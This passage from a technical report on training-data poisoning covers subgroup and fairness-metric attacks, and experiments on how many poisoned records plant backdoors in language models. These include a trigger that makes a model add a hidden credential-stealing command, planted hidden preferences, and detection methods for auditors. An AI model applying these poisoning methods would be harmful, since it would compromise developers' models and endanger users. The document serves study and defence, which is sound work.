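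Model size made the most difference for medium-sized subgroups. On a group of 314 harmless comments related to Buddhism, the smallest language model lost 2 points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82. Accuracy on the largest subgroups fell by about the same amount in every model. On the smallest subgroups, it fell by an average of only 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs, apparently because the models did not generalize from a few false records to the rest of the subgroup.

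Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, found no such relation with subgroup size. They measured the fewest poisoned records needed to make a linear classifier misclassify half of a subgroup. This number varied greatly among 2,736 subgroups of the census data. In one artificial dataset whose two classes were easy to separate, it ranged from just over 5% of the training set to just under 36%.

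Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams measured the amount of poisoned data. Gupta and colleagues flipped the same proportion of labels in each subgroup, so larger subgroups had more flipped labels. Rose and colleagues measured the poisoned data relative to the whole dataset. The teams also used different types of model.

Rose and colleagues took the best model they could find that misclassified a subgroup and compared its loss on the clean data with that of an ordinary model. The difference was the best predictor they found of how easily the subgroup could be attacked. When it was small, the attack needed few poisoned records, because clean records from outside the subgroup did little to counteract it. An auditor with enough trustworthy data could use the same calculation to decide which subgroups to examine first.

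Automatic defences have trouble with these attacks. Jagielski and colleagues proved that a learner is inherently vulnerable if it learns each subgroup's answers solely from that subgroup's records. Once false labels match or outnumber true ones in a subgroup, such a learner cannot distinguish them. But real models do not work purely this way, and the proof does not cover defences that involve people. A carefully annotated test set could expose the failure if it included enough records from the subgroup.

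The team's experiments also showed that a defence can remove honest records. One method removes the records that a model fits worst, on the assumption that they are poisoned. In a small artificial example with 20 honest records and 30 poisoned ones in a subgroup, the model fitted the poisoned records, so the method mistook the honest ones for poison. Another method found all the poisoned faces in one test, but it also removed so many honest images that it discarded 25.7% of the training set. The damage to the subgroup fell only from 22.2 points to 18.8.

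### Attacks on fairness measures

Fairness measures compare a model's decisions across groups, so they can reveal damage that average accuracy hides. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, study attacks on two common ones. The statistical parity difference is the gap between the shares of two groups that receive a favourable decision:

statistical parity difference = |P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)|.

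If a lender's model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the difference in approval rates is 0.2. The equalised odds difference compares approval rates among people with the same true outcome. Suppose the model approves 75% of group A and 60% of group B among people who would repay, a gap of 0.15. Among people who would default, it approves 30% and 20%, a gap of 0.10. The equalised odds difference is the larger of the two gaps, 0.15.

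Both measures reach their maximum of 1 if the model approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B. Chan and Tong's attack pushes a model in this direction by adding records in which the outcome matches the group. They proved that, with enough poisoned records, a naive Bayes classifier (a simple model that treats each feature as separate evidence) will decide by group alone. A real attacker cannot add unlimited records, but in experiments with small amounts of poison, the attack generally produced more unfairness than earlier methods, with similar or slightly lower accuracy.

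The attack is designed to go unnoticed by a buyer who checks only overall performance. Measuring results for the affected group would expose it, but only if the buyer knows which group to measure. An attacker who targets an unnamed cluster of similar people, as Jagielski and colleagues did, could evade any check based on a fixed list of protected groups.

### Dialect and language as targets

The way a group of people writes can serve as a trigger in a language model. In the dialect study, Abbas and colleagues tested this with African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. They had a language model write prompts in AAVE and pair them with toxic replies based on ten racial stereotypes. They mixed these examples into either 4,000 or 15,000 ordinary prompts and answers, then used the mixture to fine-tune two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. They then gave the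 models prompts in AAVE and the same prompts translated into standard American English, and used an automatic classifier to score how toxic the replies were.

| Ordinary examples | Poisoned examples | 1 billion parameters: AAVE | 1 billion parameters: standard | 3 billion parameters: AAVE | 3 billion parameters: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| About 4,000 | 4 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
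| About 4,000 | 40 | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| About 4,000 | 200 | 23.84 | 11.50 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 15,000 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 15,000 | 100 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 15,000 | 200 | 66.10 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

AAVE prompts received the more toxic replies in every row, including the one with no poisoned examples. The gap could be very large at the highest doses. With 200 poisoned examples among 15,000, the smaller model scored 66.1 on AAVE prompts and 7.4 on standard ones. The poisoned Llama models also answered hostile prompts that the original models had refused, using racial slurs that did not appear in the poisoned examples.

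The results are too erratic to show how toxicity depends on the dose. In the larger model, 50 poisoned examples among 15,000 led to a score of 16.58, but 200 led to only 2.43. Each condition has only one figure, so it is impossible to tell how much of this difference was due to chance. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models amplify the effect, but the larger Llama had the higher AAVE score in only three of the six poisoned conditions.

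Other models varied just as much. With 200 poisoned examples among 15,000, the AAVE score was 24.1 for Qwen 2.5 and 19.95 for Mistral 7B. With 100 poisoned examples, Qwen's score was below 1. Qwen sometimes replied in Chinese, which lowered its measured toxicity.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to check the replies to AAVE prompts for stereotypes, since polite language can still be demeaning. It flagged stereotypes in up to 72% of the larger Llama's replies. For Qwen, however, the share was 34% after four poisoned examples and 38% after 200 in the larger set, so GPT-4o may have been responding to something other than the poison. The researchers also tested only one dialect and did not pair the same toxic replies with standard English prompts, so the study cannot show whether AAVE is easier to poison than another way of writing.

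*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested whether web text could make models favour one company over another. It also points out that an attacker needs less text to dominate a language that has little of it online. Groups that train models in such languages are therefore more exposed.

### Comparing a dataset with a trusted sample

The most direct test for skew is to compare the dataset with a sample that the supplier did not choose. Suppose the lender in the loan example draws 100 past loans at random from the district's own archive and finds that borrowers repaid 90 of them. In the supplier's file, they repaid 200 out of 300. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, the lender divides it by its standard error:

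z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

Here p₁ is 0.90, p₂ is 0.667, and p, the repayment rate in the two samples combined, is 290 out of 400, or 0.725. The standard error is 0.052, so z is about 4.5. If both samples represented the same population, a difference this large would occur less than once in 100,000 comparisons, so a hundred trusted records are plenty to detect this omission.

Small shifts require far more. Suppose the supplier's file is very large and has a repayment rate of 88%, while the true rate is 90%. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of trusted records that gives an even chance of detecting the shift is

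n ≈ (1.96 / 0.02)² × 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 1,000.

For an 80% chance, the lender would need about 2,000. Halving the shift to one point would roughly quadruple both numbers. A supplier can therefore make the shift harder to detect by omitting fewer records, but this will also reduce the effect on the model.

A supplier can skew a sample without changing its overall rate. Suppose two districts each have 900 repaid loans and 100 defaults, and the supplier omits 450 repaid loans from district A and 50 defaults from district B. The file has 1,350 repaid loans and 150 defaults, so the overall repayment rate is still 90%. But the rate is 82% in district A and 95% in district B, and a model will learn that people in A are riskier. The lender therefore has to test each district's rate separately, and it should also ask why A has 550 records and B has 950.

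If an auditor tests 100 subgroups of an honest dataset for skew at the 5% level, about five will look skewed by chance. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests corrects for this, but it raises the z-value each test needs from 1.96 to about 3.5, so the auditor needs more trusted records.

Statisticians can also compare many features at once. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) examines four ways to measure how far a supplied sample is from the full data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The Wasserstein distance measures how much the records in one set would have to move to match the other. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes, and maximum mean discrepancy compares averages over many functions of the records.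 To decide how large a distance is suspicious, an inspector with access to the full data can draw many random samples of the same size and check whether the supplied sample is further from the full data than 95% of them.

Lafargue and colleagues studied the case of a company that gives a fairness auditor a sample of its model's decisions, chosen to make an unfair model look fair. A dataset supplier has the same opportunity. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, found that crude selection can conflict with known facts about the population, such as its age distribution, but careful selection can pass a statistical test. Lafargue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their four measures. They recommend that the party under audit not choose the sample, and that inspectors ask for larger samples, which make manipulation easier to detect.

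### Comparing suppliers, subgroups and retrained models

A buyer without a trusted sample can compare suppliers that cover the same population. If one supplier's records from a district have a repayment rate of 67% and another's have 90%, at least one file is unrepresentative, but the comparison does not show which. The gap may be innocent, since suppliers often serve different people. In the chest X-rays that Zech's team studied, pneumonia rates at two institutions differed by a factor of nearly 30 without any manipulation. Agreement between suppliers is also weak evidence that their files are representative if both bought their records from the same source.

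Testing the trained model on each subgroup can reveal the effects of both skewed samples and false labels, but it may take more test data than buyers expect. In a random test set of 1,000 records, a subgroup that makes up 3% of the population has about 30. If the model gets 90% of those right, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so a moderate loss of accuracy could easily go unnoticed. The buyer should collect extra test records from small subgroups and report the results for each subgroup separately. Clustering the test records can help find subgroups that nobody thought to specify.

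A buyer with several suppliers can also retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out one supplier's data each time. Suppose three suppliers each provide 300 loans from the district, with repayment rates of 90%, 90% and 67%. A model trained on all of them learns a rate of 82%. Without the third supplier, the rate rises by eight points to 90%. Removing either of the others lowers it by only four points, to 78%. The buyer should look most closely at the supplier whose removal changes the model most.

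Retraining the model without each supplier's data in turn measures how that data affects the model, including effects that no table of percentages would show. It needs one extra training run per supplier, and more if results vary between runs, which may be practical for a loan model but not for a large language model. It is least informative when one supplier provides all the data about a subgroup, because removing that data would make the model worse for the subgroup even if the data had not been manipulated.

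### When the reference is skewed too

Any trusted sample used for comparison may itself be skewed. For example, a lender has repayment records only for applicants it approved. If its staff used to reject most applicants from one neighbourhood, the few they accepted were probably unusually safe borrowers. Data from an honest supplier with broader coverage would then appear to contain too many defaults.

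A reference sample can be useful even if it is imperfect, because the selection rule gives the amount of skew it would need to explain a difference. In the loan example, the odds of repayment are 9 to 1 in the trusted sample and 2 to 1 in the supplier's file. If the supplier's file were representative, the lender's archive would have to include repaid loans at 4.5 times the rate at which it includes defaults. The lender knows how it drew its sample and can check whether anything in its records could have caused such a large imbalance.

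For the two-point shift, the odds are 9 to 1 and 7.3 to 1, so skew in the reference would explain the shift if repaid loans were only about 1.2 times as likely to be included as defaults. Ordinary gaps in an archive could easily cause that imbalance. Collecting 2,000 trusted records instead of 100 would make the difference statistically significant, but would not show which sample was skewed. To investigate a shift this small, the lender needs a second reference with different weaknesses, such as a credit bureau's figures or a follow-up of applicants it approved at random.

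## How many manipulated records are needed

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker needs more poisoned records when the dataset is larger. If success depends on the percentage of records poisoned, an attacker who needs 0.1% of a small dataset also needs 0.1% of a large one, which means more records. If it depends on the number of poisoned records, the same few hundred are enough for a dataset of any size.

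Whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents matters most for language models, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. If poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, a rate of 0.1% means about 7,100 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger. But if 250 documents are enough for both, the larger model is no harder to poison, and the attacker has far more places to hide them.

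### The experiment with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to test how many poisoned documents an attack needs. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and they trained each version three times.

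The poisoned documents were meant to train the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. Each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. To test a model, the team gave it 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so improbable text has high perplexity. The team counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

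With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The backdoor worked about equally well in both despite this 22-fold difference.

The team tried nothing between 100 and 250, so the true threshold could be anywhere in that range. The 13-billion-parameter model also had both more parameters and more clean text, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might offset any dilution by the clean text. Runs with half and double the usual text at a fixed model size gave similar results, but they covered only a fourfold range of data and the two smallest models.

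### Language switching and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then tested a less crude behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its training with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned records had similar attack success rates, even though those with lower poisoning rates had also trained on much more clean text. The attack needed more poisoned records when many of them were in the same batch, the group of records used to compute one update. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the link between the trigger and the switch to German.

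Fine-tuning allows a better test, because researchers can vary the clean data a hundredfold without changing the model. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 to 100,000 records to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned records again largely determined whether the attack succeeded. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the switch to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned records to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records. Those numbers are 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

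The team fitted a curve to the GPT-3.5 results, in which n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned records:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k).

Solving this for 80% success gives k = 32 when n is 1,000 and k = 37 when n is 100,000. Both are below the 50 to 90 in the actual runs, so the curve is more reliable for how slowly k grows than for the value of k itself.

Training settings mattered more than dataset size. With 1,000 records, cutting the learning rate (the size of each update) to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned records needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned records came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on later clean records mostly erased the poison's effect. A supplier doesn't control the learning rate, or the order of the records if the buyer shuffles them.

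Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, also found that the number of records needed is roughly constant. Each manipulated record paired a harmful request containing a trigger with a one-word reply, "Sure". With more than about 50 such records, models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 records gave that reply almost every time.

### Why clean records may not dilute a trigger

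The cat and dog classifier described earlier, in which only photographs with a white square change the weight b, suggests why the number could matter more than the share. If the classifier goes through the data once, each marked dog with the label "cat" raises b by

(η / B) × (1 − p),

where η is the learning rate, B is the number of photographs in a batch and p is the probability of "cat" that the classifier currently gives. The size of the dataset does not appear in this expression, so ten marked dogs have the same effect among a thousand photographs as among a million. In a real network, clean records alter the same parameters that store the backdoor, which may be why the number needed still grows a little.

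The number of poisoned records seems to matter for behaviour that a rare trigger sets off. Behaviour on ordinary inputs should depend instead on the share of poison among the records that affect those inputs. In the spam filter from the first section, three false labels among four "prize" messages cut the estimated chance of spam to 25%. Three among 400 would leave it above 99%, because the other 397 would be correctly labelled as spam.

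### When the percentage mattered

The clearest evidence that the percentage of manipulated records matters comes from an attack without a trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed one model to admire a certain person, country or religion and had it answer everyday requests briefly. They deleted answers that referred to the subject, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. The trained models often named the subject as their favourite.

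To separate the effect of number from that of share, Draganov and colleagues compared 2,000 poisoned records among 5,000 with 4,000 among 10,000. Both datasets were 40% poisoned, and they worked equally well. Draganov and colleagues point out that this contrasts with the findings of Souly and colleagues. The result is what one would expect from the spam filter, since clean answers to similar requests would pull a model back towards its usual preferences.

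The comparison is small, however. The datasets differed in size only by a factor of two, and each success rate came from 50 questions, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The kind of request also made a large difference. Training on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended requests made the model name the subject more than half the time, while the same number and share of poisoned answers to moderately open-ended requests did so less than 20% of the time.

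Earlier results are mixed. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of past work that Schrodi and colleagues nearly stopped a hidden preference from spreading by taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased model. That attack had no trigger, so the result fits the explanation. But Rando and Tramèr used a trigger and still needed to poison at least about 5% of the preference data to plant a backdoor that worked on all harmful requests. The poisoned data may lose some of its effect in the extra step of training a scoring model.

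### Closer tests from 2026

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of poisoned and clean records separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor was meant to make the model add a hidden command that sent away the user's login credentials once the date reached a chosen year. The paper counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. This never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned records, even when they made up nearly half of the dataset, but became common from about 1,000.

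These runs are strong evidence that an attack needs a minimum number of manipulated records. They are weaker evidence that adding clean records never weakens the attack, because the amount of clean data varied only from 795 to 3,181 records. Chance also had a large effect near the minimum. Four runs with the same data ended with almost identical training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

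The share of poisoned records still affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned records did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with the backdoor issued the hidden command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned records outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models had a rate that low.

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can make an attack work. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers, always for a user with the same name. The lists contained no German. A second model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did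 not have this effect.

The likely reason is that the poisoned lists never show the name and the task apart, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists show the task without the name. In a simplified regression model that the team proposes, the strength of the learned behaviour is

L = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + s·m)),

where k is the number of poisoned records, m is the number of clean ones and s is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with s = 1, 5,000 poisoned records give a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 clean ones. With only 500 poisoned records, the strength cannot exceed 0.25 however much clean data the developer adds.

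In the real experiment, the behaviour appeared with about 500 or more poisoned records among 100,000 clean ones. With the total fixed at 30,000 records, success peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when all were poisoned. An image classifier showed a similar pattern. With 500 poisoned digits, the trigger worked on 9.8% of digits from classes the team had not poisoned, and the rate rose to 60.5% after the team added 9,000 clean digits. A buyer who tests a supplier's records by training a model on them alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once those records are combined with the rest of the data.

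*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a mathematical analysis of simple classifiers, also found that raising the poisoning rate can strengthen the learned link when the trigger is faint but weaken it when the trigger is strong.

### Simple and complex behaviours

The number of records needed varies widely between experiments.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Stage of training | Poisoned records |
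|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Replying "Sure" | Fine-tuning | About 50 |
| Souly and colleagues | Replying in German | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | 250 worked, 100 did not |
| Clarke and colleagues | Replying in German, learned from lists of numbers | Fine-tuning | About 500 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Adding a hidden command | Fine-tuning | 750 to 1,000 |
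| Hu and colleagues | Running a harmful command after clean fine-tuning | Pretraining | 2,500 worked on 1.4% of requests |

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, because almost any random output counts as success. Training a model to produce one exact command, in a format it has not yet learned, is harder. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more records. The table is consistent with such an increase, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

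One difference is the length of the records. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents averaged only about 200 tokens each, or 500,000 in total. That is slightly more than the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish, yet the harmful command almost never appeared.

The two teams also measured success at different times. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish straight after pretraining, whereas Hu and colleagues tested after three further stages of clean training. Later training can remove a backdoor. When Souly's team trained their German-switching models to answer German questions in English, 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and more of this training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. That training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would be unlikely to do the same.

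Experiments have found that a roughly constant number of poisoned records is enough in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the stage of training alone does not explain why studies disagree over whether number or share matters. Whether the poison depends on a trigger is a better explanation, but nobody has tested it by planting the same behaviour with and without a trigger in datasets of several sizes. The 2026 tests that varied number and share separately all used fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues pretrained their models but kept the total amount of text fixed, so number and share fell together. None of these teams repeated the original pretraining experiment.

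### Larger models and average quality

Older work suggested that larger models need a higher share of poisoned records. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three sizes of Meta's LLaMA to label emotions in text, using a two-part trigger for the backdoor. They concluded that a poisoning rate of 3% was enough for the 7-billion-parameter model, while the 13-billion model needed at least 5% and the 30-billion model 10%.

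The largest model's attack success rate did not rise steadily with the poisoning rate. It was 96.5% when 3% of the data was poisoned, 50.3% at 5% and 100% at 10%. At 1%, the smallest model was the hardest to poison, with a success rate of 28.1% compared with 70.0% and 50.8% for the others. Differences between training runs could account for much of this variation. Later evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues' harmful command worked more often in larger models, but the preferences planted in the computational propaganda study faded more in larger models.

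A theory of pretraining poisoning from September 2026 might seem to favour the share, but it concerns a different kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how much poison worsens a model's average predictions on clean text, and do not measure backdoors. In their experiments, the relative rise in perplexity was close to

Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

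where ε is the poisoning rate. The constant C and the exponent a changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

They proved that if the loss varies smoothly with the poisoning rate, the exponent a should generally be 2, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. Their experiments gave non-integer exponents, and they reproduced such exponents in a solvable model where a few extreme records carry much of the information. If q describes how quickly extreme records become rare, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of features grows in step with the number of records, and 2 − 2/q when records are far more plentiful than features. For q = 4, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5.

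Both claims can therefore hold for the same dataset. Suppose a is 1.5 and C stays the same. If an attacker still inserts 250 documents when the training text is 22 times larger, the damage to average quality falls about a hundredfold, but the backdoor may work as well as before. A test of average quality would therefore be less likely to reveal the poison in a larger dataset.

### How many records an auditor must inspect

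If a share p of the records is poisoned and an auditor draws n of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned record is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one manipulated record, an auditor must sample about 3/p records at random, where p is the fraction of records that are manipulated. If 3% are manipulated, the auditor needs 99 records. If one in 200,000 is, the auditor needs about 600,000, which would take one person roughly five years of full-time work at a minute per record.

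If attacks need a fixed number of poisoned records, k, rather than a fixed share of the data, the auditor's sample has to grow with the dataset. The poisoned share, p, is then k divided by the size of the dataset, and the auditor has to read about 3/k of the records. For 250 poisoned records, that is 1.2% of the dataset, or 1,200 records out of 100,000 and 12 million out of a billion.

The same formula shows how much poisoning a random sample can miss. If an auditor inspects 1,000 random records and finds none poisoned, the poisoning rate is probably below 0.3%. A dataset of a million records could still contain nearly 3,000 poisoned ones, about three times as many as Pallakonda and colleagues usually needed.

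Sampling each supplier separately can greatly reduce the number of records an auditor needs to check. Suppose one supplier provided 10,000 of the million records and 250 of those are poisoned. An auditor who samples the whole dataset needs about 12,000 records for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 250, but one who samples only that supplier's records needs 119.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every poisoned record they read. If the auditor recognises only a share r of them, the sample has to be 1/r times as large. At a poisoning rate of 3%, an auditor who recognises one poisoned record in ten needs about 1,000 records instead of 99. For the lists of numbers that trained a model to answer in German, r is close to zero for anyone who judges each list by itself, so reading the whole dataset that way would not help.

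## Searching a dataset for wrong labels and planted triggers

An auditor can use a program to score every record for suspicion, then read or delete the highest-scoring records instead of reading records at random.

### Three choices in an audit

In an October 2026 study, Dey and Islam compare several audits on the same poisoned images. They break an audit down into a feature space, a score and a deletion rule.

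The feature space determines which records count as alike. For images, a neural network called an encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. The encoder can be a public one trained on other data, or part of a model that the auditor trained on the suspect dataset.

The score is a single number for each record, computed from those lists and often from the labels too. The deletion rule may then remove every record that scores above a fixed threshold, a fixed number of records with the highest scores, or a fixed share of each class.

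Even a good score can miss most wrong labels if the deletion rule is poor. SPECTRE, a method explained below, scores each class on its own scale, so a high score in one class may be ordinary in another. In one test, Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 images with the highest SPECTRE scores in the whole dataset. Of these, 2,372 came from outside the class that held almost all the wrong labels, and the audit caught only 23% of the wrong labels. Deleting the same number of images within that class would have caught 81%.

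### Scores that check each label

Neighbour disagreement measures how often a record's nearest neighbours in the feature space have a different label:

d(i) = (neighbours of record i with a different label) / k,

where k is the number of neighbours. Suppose the five nearest neighbours of a picture labelled "cat" are four pictures labelled "dog" and one labelled "cat". Its score is 4/5, or 0.8, and a rule that deletes everything above one half will remove it. An older method, Deep k-NN, uses the same idea but takes a vote, flagging a record if its label differs from the most common label among its neighbours.

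With five neighbours, the score can take only six values, so many records tie. Dey and Islam used 20 neighbours, and in one test 396 images still tied for the highest score. The method also fails wherever wrong labels outnumber correct ones, as do the defences against subgroup attacks described earlier.

Another option is to compare each record with class averages. The auditor averages the feature lists of all the records with a given label, then measures how similar a record is to each average. The score is

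p(i) = (similarity to the closest class average) − (similarity to the average for record i's own label).

A picture labelled "cat" with a similarity of 0.7 to the average dog and 0.4 to the average cat scores 0.3. A picture that is closest to its own class scores zero. Since mislabelled records distort the averages, Dey and Islam also tried what they call the trimmed version, which drops the 20% of each class furthest from its average and computes the average again.

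In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) proposed checking labels against a model's predictions. The auditor splits the dataset into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model predicts labels for records it was trained on. The auditor then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the models gave that class on records labelled as that class. For each record, the method finds the most probable class among those that reach their thresholds. If that class differs from the record's label, the label is probably wrong.

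Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for cats and 0.6 for dogs. A picture labelled "cat" is suspicious if the model gives it a 65% probability of being a dog, but a picture labelled "dog" with a 65% probability of being a cat is not, because the model usually gives cats a much higher probability than that. Counting the suspicious records for each pair of classes shows which mistakes are common. In ImageNet, for example, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the more general label "projectile".

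Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. That may be roughly right for careless labellers, who are more likely to confuse a leopard with a jaguar than with a bathtub. An attacker who picks particular pictures to relabel violates the assumption.

Training loss is the easiest score to get, because any training run produces it. It becomes less useful as training goes on, since a flexible model gradually memorises wrong labels and its loss on them falls.

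### Scores that look for an unusual cluster

If some dog pictures in a dataset contain a trigger and are labelled "cat", the "cat" class contains both pictures of cats and pictures of dogs with the trigger. Several methods look for this kind of split within each class, without checking individual labels against their records.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced one that works as follows:

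1. Train a network on the suspect dataset and use one of its later layers as the feature space.
2. For each class, find the average feature list m and the direction v in which the class varies most.
3. Score each record by how far it lies from the average in that direction, score = ((R(x) − m) · v)², where R(x) is the record's feature list.
4. Delete the records with the highest scores in each class and train a new network on the rest.

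The method works because a trigger very reliably predicts the label in the poisoned data, so training amplifies the features that respond to it. The same calculation applied to raw pixels did not make the poisoned images stand out enough.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate poisoned from clean records if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction. The averages must be about 11σ apart if 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 24σ apart if 1% is. The guarantee therefore requires a larger distance when poison is rarer, although the method may still work when the averages are closer.

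In tests on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images in one class made a backdoor work about 90% of the time. After deletion and retraining, the rate was within one percentage point of a clean model's. But the auditor has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned records, and the method deletes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 250, it would delete 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of them would be clean.

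Activation clustering divides the records of each class into two groups by their features in the network's final layer and flags the smaller group. SPECTRE refines the spectral signatures method. It estimates each class's average and spread using statistics that a few extreme records cannot easily distort, then rescales the features so that ordinary variation is equal in every direction. This should make poisoned records stand out more.

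| Method | What makes a record suspicious | Use of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | Its neighbours have other labels | Checks each label |
| Class averages | It is closer to another class's average | Checks each label |
| Confident learning | A model confidently predicts another class | Checks each label |
| Training loss | A model finds its label improbable | Checks each label |
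| Spectral signatures | It lies far out in the direction of greatest variation | Only to group records |
| Activation clustering | It belongs to the smaller of two clusters | Only to group records |
| SPECTRE | It lies far out after robust rescaling | Only to group records |

### The same test in three feature spaces

Dey and Islam tested these methods on label flips produced by FLIP, the attack that plants a trigger by changing only labels. In each poisoned dataset, 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images had flipped labels. They ran the same neighbour test on different sets of features to separate the effect of the feature space from that of the score.

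They measured detection with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Zech's team also used for pneumonia detectors. Here it is the probability that a random flipped image gets a higher score than a random unflipped one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank clean records as more suspicious than poisoned ones.

When labels were flipped to make a model classify dogs as cats, the neighbour test had an AUROC of 0.546 for detecting the flips with features from the model trained on the poisoned labels. With features from DINOv2, a public encoder that was not trained on those labels, the AUROC was 0.967.

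The first figure is close to chance because the model was trained on the wrong labels. To reduce its loss on a picture of a dog labelled "cat", the model has to represent that picture more like a cat. By the end of training, the picture's nearest neighbours are mostly cats, so its wrong label appears to fit.

The poisoned model was far smaller than DINOv2, which might have made it a worse encoder. To check, Dey and Islam trained the same small network on the correct labels and used its features for the neighbour test. The AUROC was 0.995, so the poor features came from the poisoned labels rather than the network's size. This was only a control, since an auditor who had the correct labels would not need an audit.

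Training loss came between these extremes, with an AUROC of 0.757 on the dog-to-cat flips and 0.893 on the truck-to-deer flips. That was too low to be practical, because catching 90% of the flips by loss would have meant deleting 29,393 clean images for dog-to-cat and 14,382 for truck-to-deer.

Activation clustering worked worse with a public encoder. Within the "cat" class, its AUROC was 0.903 on the poisoned model's features but only 0.122 on DINOv2's. The method depends on a cluster that forms when a model learns the backdoor, and DINOv2 never learned it. An auditor should therefore check labels with an encoder that has not seen them, but look for unusual clusters in a model trained on the suspect data.

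### What each audit deleted

An organisation loses useful data when it deletes records, so a fair comparison has to count the deletions as well as the attacks prevented. Dey and Islam retrained the model after each audit. The table gives results averaged over three training runs, for audits that used the trimmed class averages with DINOv2's features.

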